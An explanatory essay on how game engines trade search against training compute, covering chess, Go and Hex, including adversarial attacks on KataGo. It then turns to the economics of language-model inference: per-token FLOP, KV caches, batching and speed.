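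Because the gains shrink as search grows, each further Elo point takes more computation. Another 100 points would take about 1.6 times the computation at the rate Braun measured between 100 and 1,000 searches, and about 5.4 times at the rate between 10,000 and 100,000. A better network can add as much strength with much less extra computation. *Chessformer* reports that Leela's new network added more than 100 points at three different time limits, with about the same number of parameters as the old one.

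One reason for the decline is that the longer a search has run, the less often additional visits change the chosen move. Braun's 600-visit and 10,000-visit searches agreed in nearly three quarters of positions, and there the additional visits could not improve the move. The rest of the decline depends partly on how people measure strength and partly on the game.

### Human players

People also play better with more time, and in correspondence chess they may have days for a single move. Some followers of computer chess have argued that strong human players long gained more from extra time than engines did, because they looked at few moves and followed the important lines very deeply. This is plausible for older engines, but correspondence games are weak evidence for it because many players consult engines. Silver and colleagues similarly call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like"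 than Stockfish's.

The amount of computation that matches a human player is easier to estimate. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* put its results on a roughly human scale by using an older engine whose rating came from a list calibrated on games against people. Lc0 was rated above 2,200 with a single position per move, strong enough to challenge a master, and around 3,000 with 100 positions, stronger than any human. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions to match a top player, which a modern computer can search in a fraction of a second. So a top grandmaster at tournament speed plays about as well as Lc0 with between one and 100 forward passes per move.

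### Draws

Draws compress differences in chess ratings. In the Stockfish project's test with one-minute games, the version with eight times as much time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, which gave it a rating advantage of 218 points. If only the decisive games had counted, the advantage would have been about 820 points.

As draws become more common, even a player that never loses can gain only a small rating advantage. A player that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest scores 55%, which is worth 35 Elo points. Dann Corbit, who took part in the discussion of the Komodo results, saw this as a flaw in the Elo model. The engine clearly chooses better moves with an hour to think than with a second, and Corbit thought the extra draws probably just show more careful play on both sides.

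Testers can again reveal differences in strength by starting games from unbalanced openings, which give one side a real chance of winning. They can also score games in pairs, with both games played from the same opening but with colors reversed. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 but won four times as many game pairs as it lost.

Go rarely ends in a draw under the usual scoring, which is probably one reason its gains per doubling are larger than in chess. A doubling worth 199 Elo points gives an expected score of 76% against the same program with half the search. A doubling worth 27 points, like Stockfish 14's last one, gives 54%. The extra computation changed few results in that case, but it may have improved the moves more than the results suggest.

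### Perfect play

A player that already makes the best move in every position cannot improve. Programs come very close to this limit in small games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes training AlphaZero-style programs to play almost perfectly on boards up to 9×9 in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board.

Nobody knows how far chess engines are from perfect play. Many experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, two near-perfect players would draw almost every game, and extra time would not change that. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that doubling the speed once added roughly 70 points and now adds almost nothing for the top engines. This is an impression from a forum discussion and may be somewhat too pessimistic, but the small gains of Stockfish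 14 also suggest that extra speed now adds little. Stockfish 18 improved on Stockfish 17, which shows that version 17 still made mistakes a stronger opponent could exploit.

Estimates of where the gains stop have held up poorly. One participant in *Doubling of time control* fitted a curve to Komodo's gains from eight doublings and predicted that the next four would add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. Another, Kai Laskos, had earlier inferred from the data that doubling would stop helping Komodo at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, where every game against itself would end in a draw. In 2020 Laskos withdrew such general statements, because the gain from doubling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

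Laskos also pointed out that a perfect player need not have the highest rating in a given pool of players. A program that looked up the true result of every position would never turn a draw into a loss, but it might choose among drawing moves without regard for which was hardest to answer. An imperfect engine that set better traps could win more games against other imperfect engines and finish above the perfect player.

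In some games, play might not improve gradually with more search before reaching that ceiling. Blass imagined a game in which the players make 20 moves, and the winner then depends on whether the number of possible continuations of a certain length is even or odd. If working this out took 24 hours, an engine with two hours would do no better than an engine with one. In chess and Go, intermediate amounts of search help because an unfinished search still gives useful evidence about which moves are good.

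### Blind spots

More search can also stop helping because the network misjudges a whole class of positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo and showed how serious this problem can be. Their programs learned much as AlphaZero does, except that they always played against KataGo and used its network to predict its replies.

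The first successful attacker exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, then passed as well and won. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used just eight visits a move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, but it rose to 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly instead of predicting KataGo's moves from the network alone. A rule against premature passing stopped the attack.

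The researchers then trained a second attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it.

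| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Between those settings, its score rises by the equivalent of about 460 Elo over 11 doublings, or 41 per doubling. That is about a fifth of the average gain per doubling in ordinary games between one visit and 4,096, although the ranges differ and the ten-million-visit result comes from only 50 games. If the gain stayed at 41 Elo per doubling, KataGo would need about 16 times as much search as at ten million visits, or over sixteen hours per move, to win half its games.

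The search helps so little because the network makes the same error about the ring in most of the tree, and averaging cannot cancel it. A simulation can correct the error only if it gets close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate the position correctly. In the worked example with the back-rank checkmate, the refutation was one move away, so the search found it almost at once.

A human can also exploit the weakness, and at least one other program shares it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and he beat both KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits a move. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela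 Zero.

Additional training protected KataGo better than additional search did, at least against the original attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A later network with 32 visits a move won all 50 games against the attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the last figure comes from 40 games. They concluded that search makes a program harder to exploit, but that search alone will not make it fully robust.

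## How far can training replace search?

Training protected KataGo from the ring attack better than search did. In ordinary play, the two are closer substitutes, because a better-trained network can reach the same strength with less search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one is needed to replace the other in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board.

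### Jones's experiment

Jones chose Hex because the board can be any size and the simple rules run quickly on a GPU. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on all of them. This let him set perfect play to zero on the Elo scale and measure how far below it each player was, which nobody can do in chess or Go.

Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron (a unit that computes one number), and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at intervals during training and rated them in about 700 million games. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

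At each board size, he recorded the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. Ratings stayed near random play at first, then climbed steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo. That is about 150 Elo per doubling, which gives an expected score of 70% against an opponent with half the training compute. Each one-step increase in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

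All of these players searched 64 tree nodes per move, both in training and in the rating games. Jones then tested trained 9×9 networks with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, without changing their parameters. As the search grew, each network's rating rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off.

Combining the two sets of results, he found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same rating by a factor of about fifteen. If a network needs 450 nodes per move to reach a given rating, a network of the same size with ten times the training needs about 30, and one with a hundred times the training needs about 2. The search can't shrink below one node, because the program has to run the network at least once to choose a move.

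Jones had expected inference compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and he was surprised by how easily one could substitute for the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions the network might encounter.

The difference is large in absolute terms. One of Jones's networks that could learn perfect 9×9 play used about 500,000 FLOP per forward pass, so a 64-node search took about 32 million. Cutting that fifteenfold saves 30 million FLOP per move. Raising training compute from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP takes an extra 9 × 10^15, so it reduces total compute only after about 300 million moves. Jones's explanation accounts for this gap, but he did not test it separately, and it doesn't predict that a tenfold increase in training compute should replace a fifteenfold increase in search compute.

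The rate also changes with playing strength. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, replicated and extended the experiment for a 2023 survey. Among weak players, ten times the training cut the inference compute needed by a factor of about 40. Near perfect play, it took about 40 times the training to cut inference compute by a factor of 13, or roughly a fivefold cut for each tenfold increase in training. In these experiments, larger networks alone got no closer than about 500 Elo to perfect play, and only more search closed the rest of the gap. At perfect play, training and search could no longer be traded for each other, and a single combination of the two used the least compute.

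### The cheapest split

An exchange rate like this determines how a developer should divide spending between training and inference. Suppose the developer wants a fixed level of performance and expects to use the system n times. Let C be the training cost, and let the inference cost of each use be k·C^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how quickly training makes each use cheaper. The total cost is

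total = C + n·k·C^(−a)

More training raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to C is zero:

1 − a·n·k·C^(−a−1) = 0, so C = a · [n·k·C^(−a)]

The expression in square brackets is the total spending on inference, so total cost is lowest when training spending is *a* times inference spending. For Hex, *a* = log10(15), or about 1.18, so 54% of the money should go to training and 46% to inference. The number of uses affects both budgets but not their ratio.

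In this invented example, a Hex network cost $1,000 to train and reaches the desired strength with 100 nodes per move, which costs $1 a game. The table compares this network with the cheapest way to reach the same strength.

| Games | Choice | Training | Inference per game | Total inference | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | original network | $1,000 | $1.00 | $100 | $1,100 |
| 100 | cheapest split | $374 | $3.18 | $318 | $692 |
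| 1,000,000 | original network | $1,000 | $1.00 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 1,000,000 | cheapest split | $25,800 | $0.022 | $21,900 | $47,700 |

For a hundred games, the developer should train less and search about three times as much. For a million games, it should train 26 times as much and cut the search to about two nodes. Small errors in the split between training and search add little to the total cost. Training twice the cheapest amount raises it by 28%, and training half that amount raises it by 31%.

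The rule stops working when the search is down to one node. In the example, that happens after about $50,000 of training, when a game costs one cent. With 100 million games, the developer would still spend about $50,000 on training but $1 million on inference. To save more, it would have to make the network cheaper to run.

Up to that limit, spending has increasing returns. Doubling the total budget allows 2^(1+a) times as many games at the same strength, or about 4.5 times as many with the Hex figure for a. In *Train once, deploy many*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same argument about AI in general. They argue that doubling the available compute more than doubles output, because a developer can use it both to run more copies of a model and to make each copy more efficient.

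The formula assumes that a is constant, but in Epoch AI's reanalysis a falls from about 1.6 among weak players to 0.7 near perfect play. The share of spending that should go to training falls with it, from 62% to 41%. The training and search budgets stay within a factor of two of each other, even though the exchange rate changes a lot.

### A larger network or a longer search

A developer with a fixed inference budget for each move must also choose between running a large network a few times and a small one many times. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, tested this trade-off in Connect Four, where players drop tokens into an upright grid to line up four.

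They trained networks of many sizes until more training brought little improvement, then gave every player the same amount of inference compute per move. The smallest networks could run up to about a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Even so, larger networks played better over much of the range. This trend stopped holding among the largest networks, but it extended to larger sizes when the compute budget was bigger. A plausible reason is that a large network on a small budget can run too few simulations to correct its mistakes.

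This comparison leaves out training compute, which is higher for large networks. Neumann and Gros studied training compute in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game where players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, the best network size grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.6, so with a hundred times the compute, the best network was about 18 times as large. Ratings rose by about 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, less than half the Hex figure. Neumann and Gros suggest that the games or the network designs might explain the difference.

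If Neumann and Gros's rule held for chess and Go, AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero would have needed networks up to a hundred times larger to make the best use of their training compute. This is a large extrapolation, because chess and Go are far more complex than the games they studied, and AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero used a different type of network. They also point out that a smaller network can be better when the program has limited time for each move.

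However, larger networks do not always play better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that increasing network size can fail to improve play in games where positions from the end of the game are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became better at these late positions, which matter less, and worse at important early ones.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a chess program can play if it does all its searching before the game. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took about 8,864 days of Stockfish running time. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations.

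In a game, the network estimates the winning chances after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. This takes one forward pass per legal move and involves no search through the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Evaluation of each legal move | With search |
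|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

The largest network was much stronger than AlphaZero's network without search, but 171 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations. It was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Increasing the network's size from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether still larger networks would close the gap.

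The same network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. They suggest three possible reasons: people often resign in lost positions where a program would play on, people and programs rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

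The network also had trouble finishing games when it was overwhelmingly ahead. Several moves could receive the same top score, and it sometimes switched between plans without delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to check such positions and choose among the network's best moves, so the online rating includes some help from search. The network's input also left out earlier positions, so it could not detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition. Search alone would not fix this, because the game history would still be missing.

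Later networks play better with much less compute. *Chessformer* describes a Leela network that reached a rating of 2,374 with a single forward pass, using 7.6 billion FLOP per move. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached 2,299 using about 427 billion, 56 times as many. When the newer network evaluated every legal move, it gained 92 points and used about 20 times as much compute as in a single pass. It also strengthened the full Leela engine, so better training improved play both with and without search.

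Leela's networks, like AlphaGo Zero's, learn to match a search's visit counts, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that this prepares a network imperfectly for playing without search, because visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search, and because such a player reaches different positions from one that searches.

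The *Chessformer* network was trained for about two thousand further steps on games against itself, without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on forced checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but became about 260 Elo weaker in games, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of whether training has replaced search.

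Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. The evidence of how well they play against people comes mainly from fast online games, and nobody has tested such a network at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a small exhibition in which a Leela network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2,100.

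### Five techniques, mostly for language models

In a 2023 survey, Epoch AI looked for similar tradeoffs outside board games. It estimated how far each of five techniques can shift compute between training and inference while performance stays the same.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
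| Tree search (Hex) | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning | 10× | 10× |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Repeated sampling, costly to check | 10× | 28× |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

The first row means that a developer can make each use five times cheaper by spending 16 times as much on training. Pruning also saves inference compute. The developer trains a network, then deletes the parameters closest to zero and retrains, several times over. Deleting a fifth of the remaining parameters in each round until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The evidence for pruning came from image recognition.

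Repeated sampling instead makes up for less training with many attempts at each problem. It helps most when a test suite or proof checker can pick out a correct answer with little compute. The thousandfold and millionfold figures are the least certain in the table, because Epoch AI extrapolated them far beyond the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping.

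Epoch AI had too little data to estimate the tradeoff between training and inference compute for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Its general rule was that each technique reduces one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and increases the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Because many techniques work in overlapping ways, it expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless answers were easy to check.

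Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this rule to argue that AI companies should allocate similar amounts of compute to training and inference. It starts from the apparent coincidence that training a model took about as much compute as a year of OpenAI's inference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as a generated one, so training took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

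The derivation for Hex shows why this may not be a coincidence. If ten times the training cuts the inference needed tenfold, a is 1 and the total cost is lowest when the two budgets are equal. A company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could spend 10 on each and get the same performance for about a fifth of the cost. The cheapest split would make one budget ten times the other only if a were as low as 0.1 or as high as 10, and none of the techniques in the survey comes close to either.

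Epoch AI's main reservation is that the known ways to trade extra training for less inference may run out, as they do in Hex once search is down to a single node. A company with enough users would then spend mostly on inference, however well it planned. Companies also have to choose a training budget before they know how much people will use the model. The argument gives the cheapest plan for a known level of demand, so actual spending can differ considerably.

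### Small models and many samples

A developer who plans to draw many samples can take that into account when choosing a model's size. The usual guide is DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Error is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla law does not count the compute used to run the model after training.

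Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for the number of samples, k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Under the Train-to-Test scaling law, a model succeeds if at least one of its k answers is correct. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, so a fixed inference budget allows a model half the size to draw twice as many samples.

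Suppose a small model answers a question correctly 5% of the time and a large one 30% of the time. If the inference budget allows either 27 samples from the small model or 2 from the large one, the small model has a 75% chance of at least one correct answer (1 − 0.95^27), and the large one 51%. The example is invented, but its sample counts are close to those in one of the experiments.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their law to 106 trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using eight simple tasks. At equal training and inference budgets, the best heavily trained small model beat the best model chosen by the Chinchilla rule on every task. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the small model had 37 million parameters and scored 49.9%, while the Chinchilla model had 455 million and scored 27.3%. The budgets imply that the small model was trained on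 about 3,100 tokens per parameter and drew 27 samples, while the larger one was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and drew 2.

The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, although the best models were somewhat less extreme. Some scores were too low to mean much in practice. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original small model scored 0.14% and the larger one 0.07%.

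This does not necessarily contradict Neumann and Gros's finding that larger networks usually beat longer searches. They let every network train until it had nearly stopped improving, while Roberts and colleagues fixed the training budget, so their small models could train on far more data than their large ones. The tasks also differ, because a game program has to settle on one move, whereas the language models got credit for any correct answer among their samples.

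That scoring rule is the main limit on the result, because it assumes that the correct answer can be identified at no cost. Without a reliable verifier, 26 wrong answers and one right one may be less useful than a single answer from a better model. The models were also all small, and the published forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOP of training, about 400,000 times the largest budget in the experiments.

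Developers have nevertheless moved in the direction the law implies. In the talk *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (Snorkel AI, 2026), Roberts cites a Liquid AI model with 350 million parameters that was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence for the law, since a small model is also cheaper to run when users want only one answer.

### The Hex ratio outside Hex

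The fifteen-to-ten ratio should not be applied to language models. In Hex, the rules contain everything a player needs to know, so a long enough search could find perfect play even with an untrained network. But a language model that has never encountered a fact usually cannot work it out by writing more. Epoch AI therefore limited its general estimate for language models to tasks that do not depend on knowing specific facts.

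Recent measurements of language models can look more similar to the Hex result than they are. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, one group of models needed about 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.

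The factor of 14 is close to Jones's 15, but it is a ratio of tokens, not compute. Models with more training are usually larger and use more compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute is about three times as large, so inference compute would fall by a factor of only four or five. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and periods, so differences in training methods may account for part of the gap.

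The rate also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more.

The type of training also matters. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. This would make *a* equal to 0.5, so the cheapest plan would be to spend twice as much on inference as on this kind of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the estimate is based on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

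New training methods can also change the relationship between training compute, inference compute and performance. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, techniques introduced around September 2024 cut the initial training needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. Jones used the same training method throughout, so his ratio describes the trade-off between training and search for that method. A comparison of language models from different years also includes the effect of better methods.

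## What does a language model's answer cost, and in what sense is that cost fixed?

The amount of arithmetic a language model does for each token is easy to estimate and, for a given model, barely changes from one token to the next. The monetary cost of a token varies much more.

### The 2-FLOP rule

Language models generally write one token at a time, as GPT-3 does. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it draws one token according to these probabilities. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, and then each generated token needs a separate pass that can't start until the previous one finishes.

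Most of the arithmetic in a pass consists of multiplying by parameters. Suppose a layer turns three numbers into two. Each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, so the layer has six parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 12 FLOP in total. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, uses the same count for layers of any size. This gives a simple rule:

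FLOP per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters used

GPT-3 is a transformer, the standard type of network for language. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of a standard transformer as about 12 × layers × width² parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. For GPT-3 this comes to 174 billion, so nearly all of its 175 billion parameters are used in the arithmetic for every token. Each token takes about 350 billion FLOP, or two per parameter. A 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes about 1,500 times as much, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP.

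The network does the same 350 billion operations whether the next token is the "of" in "United States of America" or the first digit of a hard multiplication.

### Models that use some of their parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing function selects a few of them for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way that commercial systems separate a model's capacity from its inference compute. The model doesn't run the other experts, so the 2-FLOP rule applies only to the active parameters.

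*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a current example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download the model's parameters. The main network has 552 billion parameters. For each token, every layer uses six of its 384 selectable experts, plus one that always runs. Generating a token uses 16 billion parameters and takes about 32 billion FLOP, roughly one eleventh of the FLOP GPT-3 needs, although the model has three times as many parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which uses 49 billion of them per token and takes about 98 billion FLOP.

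In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a prompt token takes half as much compute as a generated one, because nearly all prompt tokens go through just the first 20 of the 40 layers.

Published counts of active parameters can differ slightly for the same model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion for its model without the table that turns input tokens into numbers, and 3.75 billion with it. The smaller count is better for estimating FLOP because the program looks up a row in this table instead of multiplying by it.

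### Long texts

The 2-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the operation that lets a transformer use earlier parts of the text. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. This takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues give the total as

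FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where N is the number of parameters. With GPT-3's full window of 2,048 tokens, the second term is about 4.8 billion FLOP, or 1.4% of the first. That is an average over the window. The last token has the most text to look back on, and its attention costs about twice as much. The cost of a GPT-3 token therefore varies by less than 3% between the start of the window and the end.

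Attention takes up a larger share of the compute in longer texts. A network of GPT-3's shape would use as much compute on attention as on its parameters at about 74,000 tokens, and over 13 times as much at a million.

Newer designs avoid most of this computation. In nearly every layer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attends to at most 512 entries from the earlier text, plus the most recent 128 tokens. It has to search the text to find those entries, but only four of its 40 layers search all of it. DeepSeek reports that going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter. It counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers, so this is not a plain FLOP count.

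The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them in a KV cache. Without the cache, it would reprocess the whole text for every new token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, it would process about 625,000 tokens instead of 1,500.

The cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's cache takes up 4.7 megabytes per token, or almost 10 gigabytes for a full window. The part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, or less than one gigabyte for a million tokens.

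### Memory traffic and batching

A chip also has to move the model's parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many companies use to run language models, can do about 10^15 FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.3 terabytes a second from memory. In the time it takes to read one two-byte parameter, it can do about 600 FLOP, but generating a token for a single user takes only two FLOP per parameter.

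Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to compute the next token of every request.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long. If each parameter takes p bytes and the chip does C operations and reads B bytes a second, the batch size is

b = p·C / (2·B)

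An H100 running a model with two-byte parameters can batch about 300 requests before the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters from memory. Until then, another request adds almost nothing to the time for a pass. Larger batches make everyone wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

The table applies this reasoning to GPT-3 on eight H100s, at Erdil's price of $2 an hour per chip. It leaves out communication delays between chips, so real costs would be higher.

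| Requests in the batch | Text per request | Data to read per pass | Time per pass | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very short | 350 GB | 13 ms | $59 |
| 30 | very short | 350 GB | 13 ms | $2.00 |
| 30 | 2,048 tokens | 640 GB | 24 ms | $3.60 |
| 300 | very short | 350 GB | 13 ms | $0.20 |

The FLOP per token is almost the same in every row, but the cost per token varies by a factor of 300. The eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, and after the parameters are loaded, the remainder holds the keys and values of only about 30 full-length requests. So with GPT-3's design, a batch of 300 is possible only if the requests are short.

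Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading keys and values, because each request has its own. Erdil works through the case of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, every new token requires reading 36 gigabytes of keys and values. With more than seven such requests in a batch, reading the keys and values takes longer than reading the parameters. Reading the keys and values costs about $6 per million generated tokens, however many users share the chips.

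A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic, but in a large batch it reduces memory traffic only a little, because different requests use different experts and the chips have to read nearly all of them. If the router picked experts at random, one request would use 1.6% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's selectable experts, 64 requests would use 63%, and 300 would use 99%. To keep the chips' arithmetic circuits busy, the model needs a batch roughly 35 times as large as an ordinary model would need at the same numerical precision.

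Reading a prompt is cheaper per token than generating an answer because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens at once. For Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, Erdil estimates that chips use about 17% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text and probably at least 50% when reading prompts. A prompt token should therefore cost about a third as much as a generated one, even though both take about the same number of FLOP. Erdil notes that OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o had about this ratio.

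### Speed and cost

Users often want fast answers, which cost more to generate. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, divides the time for a forward pass into arithmetic, memory traffic, data transfer between chips, and fixed delays that occur however little data the chips send. A provider can spend less time on memory traffic by dividing the model among more chips, so that each reads fewer parameters. But the chips must then exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer with more chips.

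In a simplified version of Erdil's model with G chips, the time to generate one token is about

time = 2k·√G + W / (G·B)

W is the size of the parameters in bytes, and B is the memory bandwidth of one chip (the number of bytes it can read per second). The delay k is the number of layers times the number of exchanges per layer times the delay for one message. The first term grows with √G because the work is laid out in a grid, so each exchange involves only the chips in one row or column. Setting the derivative to zero gives the fastest arrangement:

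G = (W / (k·B))^(2/3), with time = 3·k^(2/3)·(W/B)^(1/3)

For GPT-3 on H100s, Erdil gets 42 chips and a top speed of 148 tokens a second.

According to the formula, the shortest possible time is inversely proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth therefore raises the top speed by only 26%, and doubling the speed would take eight times the bandwidth. Faster memory helps so little because it doesn't shorten the delays between chips.

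The square-root result describes how the time grows with model size. W is proportional to the number of parameters N, so the last factor in the formula grows as N^(1/3). Larger models also have more layers, which increases k. If the number of layers grows as N^(1/4), as it roughly did in a series of DeepMind models, k^(2/3) grows as N^(1/6). The product of the two factors grows as N^(1/2), so a model with four times as many parameters generates text half as fast.

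Erdil compares this with the best published times for Google's PaLM models, which were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The agreement is good for such a simple rule, though Erdil cautions that some of the factors it leaves out probably cancel each other out.

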